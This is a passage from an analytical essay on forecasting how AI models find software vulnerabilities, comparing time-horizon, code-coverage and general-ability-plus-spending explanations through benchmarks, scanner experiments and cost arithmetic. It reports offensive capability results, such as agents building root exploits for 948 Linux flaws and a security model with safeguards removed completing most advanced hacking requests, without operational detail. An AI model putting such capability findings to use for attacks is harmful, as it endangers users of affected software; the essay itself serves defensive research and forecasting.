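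In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to narrow a project down to the files that need fixing. They tested 27 models on 500 real vulnerabilities in 290 projects. For each vulnerability, a model received a general description of the type of flaw, could use up to 15 commands to list, search and read files, and then had to name the files that the real fix had changed. The score combines the share of the model's named files that were correct with the share of the correct files it found, and a perfect answer scores 1. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged 0.229. No model named a correct file on 38% of the tasks, and the average score fell from 0.598 in the smallest projects to 0.058 in the largest.

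These results support the objection because they show that isolating the code skips a step every model does badly. But they also help Fort's case. A model limited to 15 commands can't read a large project, so it has to guess where to look, as the brilliant detective must. If strong models guess this badly, reading everything looks like a better approach. Models that used more of their commands also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72), although this may only mean that better models keep working longer.

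Specialised training seemed to close the gap between small and large models, but also to increase false alarms. Antares-3B, a three-billion-parameter model trained for this kind of search, scored 0.223, almost level with GPT-5.5. When Priyanshu and colleagues gave it the same projects after the fix, it still named files in 97% of them, compared with 72% for GPT-5.5. Some of those files may contain other, unrecorded flaws, but hardly enough to explain such high figures.

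### A scanner that reads every file

A week after the first article, Fort's *System Over Model* answered the objection with nano-analyzer, a scanner that avoids the guessing by reading all the code. It handles each file separately. First, a small model writes a briefing on the file, describing what it does, where outside data enters and which buffers have a fixed size. In a second request, the model looks for flaws, using the briefing and some worked examples. It then reviews each suspected flaw several times, with the help of text searches of the rest of the code, and gives a verdict in a final request. The scanner doesn't run the code, and the model never chooses what to read next.

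Fort tested it on the whole file that contains the FreeBSD flaw, 1,653 lines long, before and after the fix. Across six models, it found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and in 17 of 18 runs on the patched file it correctly didn't report it. Three of the models had also taken part in the earlier retest:

| Model | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: patched version cleared | nano-analyzer on the whole file: flaw found | nano-analyzer on the whole file: patched version cleared |
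|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

With nano-analyzer, these three models gave fewer false reports but missed the real flaw more often. That is a good tradeoff for a scanner that reads millions of lines, since a second pass can recover a missed flaw and every false report takes up someone's time. The numbers are small, though, and "cleared" means only that the scanner didn't report this particular flaw. It may have raised other false alarms about the same file.

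Fort then ran nano-analyzer on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had passed the scanner's own checks. Fort examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from coding assistants, and several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them, in the same part of the kernel as the famous flaw, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. The weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, cost under $100.

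This is decent evidence that small models can find new bugs without anyone showing them where to look, but weaker evidence of how many they can find. Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 findings were real bugs, and nobody knows how many real bugs were among the hundreds of other findings or in the files where the scanner reported nothing. Fort also doesn't report that the scanner found the subtle OpenBSD flaw.

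The low price also creates a difficulty for the view. If anyone can read an entire kernel for less than $100, coverage won't be scarce for long, and once a system has read all the code, *c* can't rise any further. Progress then has to come from spotting subtler flaws or from checking reports more cheaply. Fort concedes that nano-analyzer would probably miss most of the flaws that AISLE's commercial system has found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The full-sized GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs on the one OpenSSL flaw chosen for close testing, while its two smaller versions succeeded in one run each. The commercial system must therefore do more than read every file. That extra work presumably explains results such as the one Fort (2026) presents as support for the view in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

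### An independent rerun

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar repeated part of the experiment. The test ran nano-analyzer on the roughly 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw, about 20,000 lines, with two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. The researcher teaches a course on building such systems.

At first both models seemed to miss the flaw. Gemma 4 31B described a length check that doesn't exist and dismissed the problem. GPT-OSS-20B found the flaw but rated it uncertain, valid and uncertain in its three reviews, so the scanner dropped it. Both misses were largely bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated Gemma's scan of that file 17 times, it found the flaw every time, and GPT-OSS-20B's reviews kept the flaw in 11 of 14 repeats. A single run can badly understate what a model can find, which matters for forecasts based on one-off tests.

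Many false positives remained. Gemma's run produced 30 findings that passed all the checks. After reading each one against the code, clearbluejar judged that only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the flaw in question. At the same rate of findings per file, a scan of all 35,000 files in the kernel would produce about 21,000. The real number would be lower, because these files handle more data from the network than most. Fort's scan left only hundreds. But the comparison shows that a small change in the quality of checking can create a lot of work.

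The researcher then added a stage in which the same model traces each finding back to a point where outside data enters and checks whether an attacker could control the value that causes the problem. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to five and GPT-OSS-20B's 21 to four. When given a correct report of the FreeBSD flaw, the new stage kept it in all five runs. The remaining findings still needed checking by hand, but the improvement came entirely from the system, since the models had not changed. This result is the best independent support for Fort's emphasis on checking as well as coverage.

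### Three meanings of breadth

Arguments about breadth combine three claims about what discovery depends on: the total amount of code that models cover in many short readings, the amount of code a model can process at once, and the number of kinds of flaw a model can recognize. All three could be true, but each would make discoveries grow for a different reason, and the experiments provide more evidence about some than others.

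Nano-analyzer tests the claim that discovery follows the **total code covered**, which is the version closest to what Fort means. De Wachter and colleagues tested it on a larger scale, across more than 4,000 software projects. Fixed rules first picked out suspicious functions, such as those resembling code that had needed a security fix elsewhere. A model with about four billion parameters then ranked these functions, and stronger AI agents and human reviewers worked down the ranking, checking the candidates they reached. The study confirmed 187 memory-safety flaws.

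The small model helped only modestly. On 75 known vulnerabilities, it ranked the right function among the top 25 in its project only 21% of the time, about 1.4 times as often as a random ordering of the same candidates. De Wachter and colleagues found that the main limit was which code the rules covered. Their results therefore support Fort's claim that coverage and direction matter more than the size of the model doing the first reading. The results don't show that small models can do the whole process, because the study used stronger agents to confirm the flaws and didn't evaluate that stage.

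A model can also read more by reading the same code again. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) at AISLE built a test from 95 of the 287 CVEs credited to the company by July 2026. They gave ten small or cheap models the files that contained each flaw, without describing it, and let each model read them four times. The best model rediscovered 65 of the 95 flaws, or 68%. Each model found 12 to 20 more flaws in four readings than in one, and combining models helped further. Three inexpensive models with twelve readings between them found 70 flaws for $66, while the best single model found 65 in four readings for $128.

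The gains from rereading shrink quickly, however. On average, one reading found 68% of what four readings found, so a model that found 50 flaws in four readings would typically find 34 in one. If every flaw were equally easy to find, and each reading were a fresh chance, four readings would find

$$95 \times \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{34}{95}\right)^4\right) \approx 79$$

The real figure is 50 because the flaws differ greatly in difficulty. The first few readings find the easy ones, and further readings mostly find them again. With the briefing stage switched on, all ten models missed the same 11 flaws in all four readings. Nine of the 11 were in programs written in C, the language of most operating systems and much internet infrastructure. For flaws like these, *p* is close to zero for every model in the test, so more reading of the same kind won't help much.

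HoF-Bench is also biased toward this view in some ways. AISLE's system had already found every flaw in it, so the set leaves out flaws that such systems tend to miss. The models were told which files to read, and the median total was only 911 lines, so the test provides little evidence about searching a whole program. It also doesn't measure false positives, because every set of files contained a known flaw and nobody checked the other findings. Simecek and colleagues disclose both these limits and their employment by AISLE.

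Models did worse on the two flaws that Fort used when they saw more of the program, though they should have done better if this kind of breadth drove discovery. Semgrep, which sells tools that scan code using fixed rules, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and then only the vulnerable function. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports eight attempts for each model under each condition, with a plain request to find the vulnerability.

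In 80 attempts on whole files, the models made the right function their main finding only three times, and no answer was completely correct. On the FreeBSD file, Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight attempts, but each time it put forward a different problem first. When shown only the function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both explained part of how the FreeBSD flaw works in all eight attempts, and they identified at least part of the OpenBSD flaw every time. The evidence of improvement is in these explanations, because a model shown only one function has no other to name. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts, even when shown only the function.

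These large models failed on the same FreeBSD file in which nano-analyzer's small ones usually succeeded, but the two tests were set up differently. Semgrep used a bare prompt and scored mainly the first problem each model reported. nano-analyzer supplies a briefing and worked examples, and it can report several problems per file, any one of which counts as a success. Semgrep's result therefore shows that a whole file is too much for one unguided request, but it doesn't show that models need a person to find the function for them.

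Models can also narrow the search themselves. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first divided a file into chunks, and separate copies then examined one chunk each but could also look elsewhere in the code. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in three runs out of three. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, but GPT-5.4 never did, although both followed the same procedure, so the choice of model still mattered. Vidoc, which sells a security product, puts the cost at under $30 a file. At close to $30 a file, scanning all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel would cost about a million dollars, so choosing where to look would still matter.

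A narrow view of the code is a disadvantage when the evidence for a flaw is scattered. In HoF-Bench the typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript programs and 31% of those in C, and larger files made flaws harder to find. Simecek and colleagues speculate that the C flaws depend on conditions that build up over many function calls, often outside the files the model was reading. Finding them would mean gathering and combining facts from several places, which is much closer to the long chains of work that METR's horizon is supposed to measure.

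Fort's first experiments provide almost no evidence about whether models know many kinds of flaw, since they involved only two real flaws, both in C. The prompts in nano-analyzer concentrate on memory errors such as missing length checks. HoF-Bench is broader, with 39 categories that range from memory errors to faulty permission checks, and programming language predicted success better than the category of flaw did. Fort also cites a ranking from the University of California, Berkeley, that puts AISLE first for the variety of flaws its system has found. But a company that scans many kinds of program will find many kinds of flaw, even if its models know no more than anyone else's.

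One of Vidoc's failures shows more clearly why such knowledge matters. The model was looking for a flaw in wolfSSL, another encryption library, that could let it accept a signing method unsuited to the key in use. In the closest run, the model read the right code and noticed a missing check, but it thought the check concerned the length of the data and so predicted the wrong consequence. Knowing more about how signatures go wrong might have corrected that mistake, but reading more code wouldn't have. A developer could supply that knowledge through training or a better prompt without lengthening the model's time horizon.

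## The view that discovery follows general ability and money spent on computing

The third view is that the trends described in the other two have underlying causes. It holds that models complete longer chains because they have become more able in general, and that systems read more code because someone pays for more computing. If so, a forecaster would do better to track general ability and spending on computing directly.

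General ability and spending on computing need separate evidence, because a model can improve without anyone spending more to run it, and a security team can spend more on running an old model.

### Security skill as a by-product

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the best-known argument that discovery follows general ability. It reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and it attributes these skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. In one internal test, each model got a single run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Claude Opus 4.6 caused fewer than 300 crashes in the two mildest categories and Mythos caused 595, so the improvement did not come from more attempts.

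However, the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out training a model on a great deal of debugging, or on code full of security fixes, without aiming at hacking. Outsiders can't check what went into the training. Autonomy, one of the general improvements Anthropic lists, is close to what a time horizon measures, so the claim fits the first view nearly as well as it fits the third.

If security skill is a by-product of general ability, a score for general ability should predict it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve relates a model's index value to its expected score. The justification for using one scale is that models tend to rank in a similar order on different tests. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means the same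 order and 0 means unrelated orders. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones.

So a model's general score helps a lot in predicting its score on an unfamiliar test, but the gap between 0.79 and 0.68 suggests that models also have strengths in particular subjects. Some of the agreement probably arises because newer models beat older ones at almost everything.

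Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a hacking version of the index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. If the by-product account is right, Mythos should be about as far ahead on general ability. If its lead on security tests were much larger, something besides general ability would have to explain the difference.

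The hacking index mostly measures how well models build exploits, so it is better evidence about hacking in general than about discovery. According to Epoch AI, the best models had nearly mastered every public benchmark it knew of for finding vulnerabilities in source code.

The index and the time horizon do agree on how far open-weight models lag behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives a lag of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3 on the hacking index, and Lyptus's horizons give 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5. Some agreement was likely because the two measures share several benchmarks. Still, the agreement adds to the suspicion, raised by Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, that a time horizon is a general score expressed in hours.

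### What security training adds

Models trained specifically for security work are the obvious evidence against the by-product account. OpenAI has released several, each built on a general model, and each should have similar general ability to the model it was built on. If security skill were purely a by-product, the two should also do about equally well on security tests.

According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 26% for the general GPT-5.5. The scores were much closer on CyberGym, where a model has to trigger a flaw from a description. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, but the top scores on that test are near the maximum, which leaves less room for a gap.

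OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6-Cyber with its general parent, GPT-5.6 Sol, on four tests, with mixed results. The security model did better on ExploitGym and on a test of finding new flaws in current software and judging their severity. It did worse on an open-ended test of discovery and report writing, which OpenAI attributes to its reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed. On ExploitBench, a harder exploit-building test, the general model led when both were limited to 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600. A turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result.

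Even the security model's wins are hard to interpret. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to use more tokens, so some of its advantage may come from more computing. It also refuses far less often, which alone could help a security team find more flaws with it. It completed 95% of a set of advanced hacking requests, while its parent completed 2% even with OpenAI's external safeguards removed.

OpenAI and an outside tester disagree about the size of the gap between the latest pair of models. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Cyber better than the general GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks. The testing company Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. This exception suggests that training can help a model complete longer chains of steps in one field without much change in its general ability.

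Progress between generations can outweigh such training. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, a general model, its highest rating for hacking ability, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber, the previous generation's specialist. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But a new generation also brings gains specific to security. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company was investing in its models' security skills while their capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% to 76% in three months. Over roughly the same period, models went from near zero to about 60% on Irregular's hardest tasks, which Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributes to a combination of better reasoning, better-chosen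 training data and better scaffolds.

General ability therefore seems to account for a large part of security skill, but calling that skill a "by-product" is too strong for the field as a whole. A forecaster who relied on an index of general ability would miss a jump in security skill caused by a developer deciding to train for it.

### How much a larger budget buys

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan describes an experiment in which agents built more than 40 exploits across six scenarios. He concludes that attackers will soon be limited by how many tokens they can process over time rather than by how many hackers they employ. His conclusion concerns building exploits and breaking into networks. Whether it also holds for finding vulnerabilities depends on what extra tokens achieve.

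AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and Irregular tested models on hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model can process that much text at once, so the scaffolds condensed the earlier history as the attempt went on. Success rose with the budget for old and new models, but the models released in November 2025 gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

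On AISI's tasks, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, which means that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Suppose an invented model never succeeds with one million tokens and gains five points with every doubling. If *B* is the budget in millions of tokens, its success rate *S* is

$$S = 0.05 \times \log_2 B$$

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Tokens spent per success |
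|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0% | no successes |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 4 million | 10% | 40 million |
| 8 million | 15% | 53 million |
| 16 million | 20% | 80 million |
| 32 million | 25% | 128 million |
| 64 million | 30% | 213 million |

Going from 2 to 4 million tokens raises the success rate by five percentage points, and so does going from 32 to 64 million, which takes sixteen times as many extra tokens. The model would need about a billion tokens per attempt to reach 50%. These numbers are similar to AISI's own illustration, in which a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

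The last column is the **cost per success**, a measure Irregular proposed. Here it is the number of tokens used in all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget the cost per success is very high, because nearly every attempt ends before the model can finish. It falls as a larger budget lets more attempts finish, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong or face a problem the model can't solve. In the invented example, the lowest value is about 38 million tokens per success, at a budget of just under three million tokens per attempt. The later figures are somewhat too high because the column counts every attempt as using its whole budget, when successful attempts stop early. Even so, AISI and Irregular saw the same fall and rise on their difficult tasks.

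A security team with a fixed amount of money must therefore choose between a few long attempts and many short ones. Sixteen attempts at 4 million tokens cost as much as one at 64 million. If each short attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the sixteen will succeed 81% of the time, compared with 30% for the long attempt. But a 10% success rate could also mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, in which case repeating short attempts would solve no more tasks. Some tasks were solved only with more than 10 million tokens, which suggests that some problems need a long attempt. The earlier finding that rereading code brings quickly shrinking gains also suggests this.

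A single attempt costs little. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit and always less than $60. Irregular's cost up to $20 on most hard tasks and close to $100 on a few. The expense comes from repeating attempts over many targets. In the largest published example, AI agents built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw.

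A model must be able to sustain a long piece of work to make use of 50 million tokens, so the returns to spending depend partly on something like a time horizon. Earlier models had mostly stopped improving at modest budgets because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that the pattern may not hold outside hacking.

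### Separating ability from spending

AISI tested the effects of general ability and computing budget separately in a study of seven models on two cyber ranges. For a given model, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on a simulated company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. On that range, the improvement in models over those 18 months raised performance far more than a tenfold increase in tokens did.

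Work closer to real flaws shows the same thing. Anthropic tested whether six models could use the fixes for 18 Firefox vulnerabilities to produce working demonstrations of the flaws, allowing up to three million tokens for each of three trials. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on two, Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Spending more on Opus 4.5 would probably have helped, but it was far behind the other two. Because a published fix shows where the flaw is, however, the test provides little evidence of how well models search for flaws.

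Outside such tests, better models tend to come with larger budgets. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos. Anthropic's programme also included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Epoch AI concludes that the extra spending may explain much of the rise, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if people had put the same effort into using them. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, and reported four false positives.

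The size of the Linux result also has mixed causes. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber built exploits for 948 flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol built them for 166 with the same scaffold. GPT-6 Cyber was a generation newer and also had security training, so the sixfold difference can't be credited to general progress or security training alone.

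### Budgets also change the time horizon

If spending affects success, it must affect any horizon calculated from success rates. Lyptus's study gives the clearest example. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon in that study rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the token budget rose from two million to ten million. That is about 1.8 doublings, equal to about ten months of progress in models at Lyptus's recent pace of one doubling every 5.7 months.

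Some of that gain may be an artefact. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, so the model got a second chance at those and kept all its earlier successes. If two attempts at a task are independent, a model with a 29% chance on each has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. On the logistic curve described earlier, with *β* equal to 1, a 29% chance corresponds to a task 2.4 times as long as the horizon. A second chance alone could then have raised the horizon from 3.1 hours to about 7.5. The true effect is probably smaller, because models often fail the same task every time and so real attempts aren't independent. Rerunning every task at ten million tokens would show how much of the gain came from the extra budget.

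AISI likewise found that larger budgets lengthened horizons, and warned that estimates made with small budgets are too low. A horizon therefore depends on both the model and its budget. This complicates forecasts that apply METR's trend to hacking, because AISI notes that METR's results suggest software tasks may not benefit from very large budgets in the same way. Two models with equal horizons for software work could differ considerably in the vulnerabilities they would find with an extra million dollars of computing.

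### If the same ability keeps getting cheaper

On the spending view, the price of computing matters as much as the size of budgets. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks, and they estimate that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter after two years.

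None of the five benchmarks covers security. But if prices fell at the same rate there, the FreeBSD kernel scan estimated earlier at a million dollars would cost about $80,000 after one year and $6,000 after two. A fixed budget would then cover far more code every year, even if the best models stopped improving.

For tasks where success follows the logarithm of the budget, the effect would be much smaller. A 13-fold fall in price gives about 3.7 doublings of the computing a fixed budget buys, so the invented model in the table would gain about 18 percentage points a year at constant spending. Its success rate would rise in a straight line even as the price fell exponentially. Cheaper computing should thus lead to a rapid increase in the discovery of flaws that short readings can catch, but only steady progress on those that need long attempts.

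Falling prices can't explain the measured growth in hacking horizons, because AISI and Lyptus both held the number of tokens fixed as they compared models. An estimate based on prices happens to give a similar rate. Taking Lyptus's rerun at face value, 13 times the tokens would lengthen a horizon about sevenfold, which means a doubling every 4.3 months, compared with the 4.7 months AISI measured and the 5.7 Lyptus measured. The measured trends are evidence of better models, and cheaper computing adds further growth.

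Even then, a forecaster can't simply add the 13-fold figure to the gains from better models, because part of the fall comes from newer small models doing what only large ones could do before, which is itself progress in ability. Other estimates also differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites falls of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year in the cost of a correct answer on two mathematics tests. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved over a year, but that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Vulnerability work with long attempts looks more like Zhu's completed tasks than a multiple-choice exam. If the cost of each successful discovery stays flat, discoveries will grow only as fast as budgets do.

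### A rival or a common explanation

In its broad form, this view includes the other two. General ability makes each step of a long chain more reliable, as the first view requires, and helps a model recognise a flaw in the code it is reading. Money pays for the coverage on which the second view depends. But a view that attributes every discovery to a better model or a bigger budget is hard to disprove and of little use for forecasting.

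It becomes a real rival if it makes a stricter claim, that once someone knows a model's general ability and the budget, its time horizon adds nothing to the forecast. Testing this would take two models with the same general score but clearly different horizons on long hacking tasks. Researchers would give both the same amount of money to search the same unfamiliar programs, once through many short readings and once through a few long investigations:

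| View | Which model finds more? | Which use of the money works better? |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery follows task length | The one with the longer horizon | Long investigations, for deeply hidden flaws |
| Discovery follows code read | Neither, if both read the same code | Short readings |
| Discovery follows ability and spending | Neither | No firm prediction, but more money finds more either way |

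Suitable pairs of models are rare because horizons and general scores rank models so similarly. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are close to such a pair, if Irregular is right that they differ mainly on long tasks. GPT-6 Cyber has found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. If Astra found about as many in the same version of Firefox at the same cost, GPT-6 Cyber's longer chains would have added little. If Astra found far fewer, and mostly missed the flaws that took GPT-6 Cyber the longest to confirm, general ability and spending would not fully explain discovery.

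## Is finding a vulnerability one long task or many short ones?

The three views differ most clearly on what counts as a long task. For METR, a task has to be a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split into independent parts. METR therefore counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, even though solving them all takes 1,000 hours. It treats searching ten million words for a few items the same way, because many people or copies of a model could each search a share of the words.

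A search for vulnerabilities can resemble that haystack. Suppose an expert examines the library program's 200 files for an hour each and finds a flaw in the last one. The discovery took 200 hours, but under METR's rule it was a one-hour task done 200 times, so a model with a one-hour time horizon could attempt every part. The search can only be split this way if the expert could have judged each file without reading the others. If each file needed eight hours of experiments, splitting up the search would still leave 200 eight-hour tasks.

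### How Anthropic searched OpenBSD

Anthropic's searches with Claude Mythos Preview consisted of many separate runs, each with many steps. Carlini and colleagues first had the model rate every file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet would get a 5. They then started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest rated. Each agent had a short request to find a vulnerability and a working copy of the program, cut off from the internet.

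An agent read the code, guessed at a flaw, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this as needed. It then reported either that it had found nothing or a flaw with steps to reproduce it. A final agent checked whether the reported flaw was real and interesting, which removed genuine flaws that would affect almost nobody.

On OpenBSD, about a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. A forecaster should therefore use the cost of the whole search, which comes to up to $500 per finding if "several dozen" means about 40. A search of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

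METR's rule would divide the OpenBSD search into a thousand tasks, but each one involved much more than a brief look at some code. The average run cost up to $20, enough for about 36,000 requests of 5,000 tokens each to the smallest model in Fort's experiments. To find the main flaw, the agent also had to connect the number wraparound described earlier with two mistakes that each looked harmless.

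Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a similar search of more than fifty of the company's code repositories and calls vulnerability research "narrow and parallel by nature". Cloudflare estimates that a single agent session can usefully cover about 0.1% of a 100,000-line program before the model runs out of room for more text. At that rate, covering the program once would take about a thousand sessions. Cloudflare instead runs about fifty agents at a time and assigns each agent one kind of attack to look for in one part of the code.

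The parts of a program are not fully independent, and agents can search them in parallel partly because other agents connect them. Before the search starts, an agent maps the program and marks where outside data enters, so that every later agent has this context. Afterwards, other agents try to disprove each finding and trace whether an attacker could reach the flaw through other programs that share the code.

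### Many attempts and long chains

Some simple arithmetic shows when extra attempts can make up for a lack of skill. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts finds it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. A model that almost always fails can therefore be useful, as long as attempts are cheap and successes are easy to identify. Memory errors suit this approach because a monitoring tool can detect them while the program runs. Anthropic reported 112 Firefox bugs that it had found with Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

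A chain of dependent steps is different because, in the simple model used earlier, one mistake makes the whole attempt fail. One of AISI's simulated networks has 32 steps. An AI that is 95% reliable at each step would complete a chain of that length about 19% of the time, compared with about 52% for an AI that is 98% reliable.

A search like Anthropic's combines the two, because each attempt is itself a chain. The average number of attempts needed for one success is then one divided by the chain's chance of success:

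| Steps in the chain | Attempts per success at 95% per step | Attempts per success at 98% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 128 | 710 | 13 |
| 256 | about 500,000 | 176 |

At 32 steps, the weaker model needs fewer than three times as many attempts as the stronger one, so it is cheaper overall if each attempt costs a third as much. At 256 steps, it needs nearly 3,000 times as many. If each attempt costs a hundredth as much, the weaker model is cheaper overall only for chains of up to about 148 steps. Real models sometimes recover from mistakes, which would change that limit, but extra attempts would still make up for lower skill much more easily on short chains.

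The chance of success also depends on how the attempts are spread across files. Suppose a program has 1,000 files, one of them contains a flaw, and the model always spots it when it reads that file. If each run picks a file at random, *p* is 0.001 and a thousand runs have a 63% chance of finding the flaw. If each run takes a different file, as in Anthropic's method, one of the thousand runs is certain to find it.

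Neither one long search nor many short ones will work if the method can't find the flaw. FFmpeg's developers and outside researchers had tested it with millions of randomly generated videos but missed a 16-year-old flaw. The flaw appears only when a video splits a single frame into 65,536 slices, and ordinary videos use a handful. Testing millions more random videos would probably not have found it either. Mythos found it in a search that started from the code.

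Repeated attempts can also fail for a shared reason. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a flaw is a kind the model never recognises, and otherwise each attempt has a 10% chance of finding it. The model then has a 6% chance of finding the flaw in one attempt and a 39% chance in ten, but its chance can never exceed 60%, however many attempts it makes. GPT-5's consistent failures on some of METR's tasks suggest a similar limit.

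A different method may get past such a limit. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) compares CrossHair, a tool that works out which inputs would make a function misbehave, with a model that looks for bugs directly. On eleven web applications, the model found 1,824 reproducible bugs and CrossHair found 221. But the model missed a third of the bugs CrossHair found, mostly ones that only unusual input values trigger. The model might have found some of these if it had tried again, but the pattern suggests that it tends to miss bugs of this kind.

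### How much code to show a model

Anyone who divides up a search has to decide how large to make the pieces. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (May 2025), Heelan tested two sizes on ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan had already found a flaw there by hand, in which the program can try to use a user's record after discarding it. Understanding this flaw requires reading about 3,300 lines of code. Heelan gave those lines to OpenAI's o3, told it which type of flaw to look for, and repeated the request 100 times. The model had no tools and could not run the program.

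It found the flaw in eight of the 100 runs, reported no flaw in 66, and produced false positives in most of the rest. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw three times and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did. Sonnet 3.5 might still be able to find it, because a model with a 2% chance of success per run would fail 100 times in a row about 13% of the time.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, enough to cover every command that ksmbd handles, and it found the flaw only once in 100 runs. At these rates, o3 would read about 41,000 lines for each success with the smaller input and 1.2 million with the larger one. Even if it took ten of the smaller inputs to cover every command, o3 would read only about a third as much for each success. But a rate based on one success is very uncertain, and Heelan could choose a good smaller input because he already knew how much code the flaw involved.

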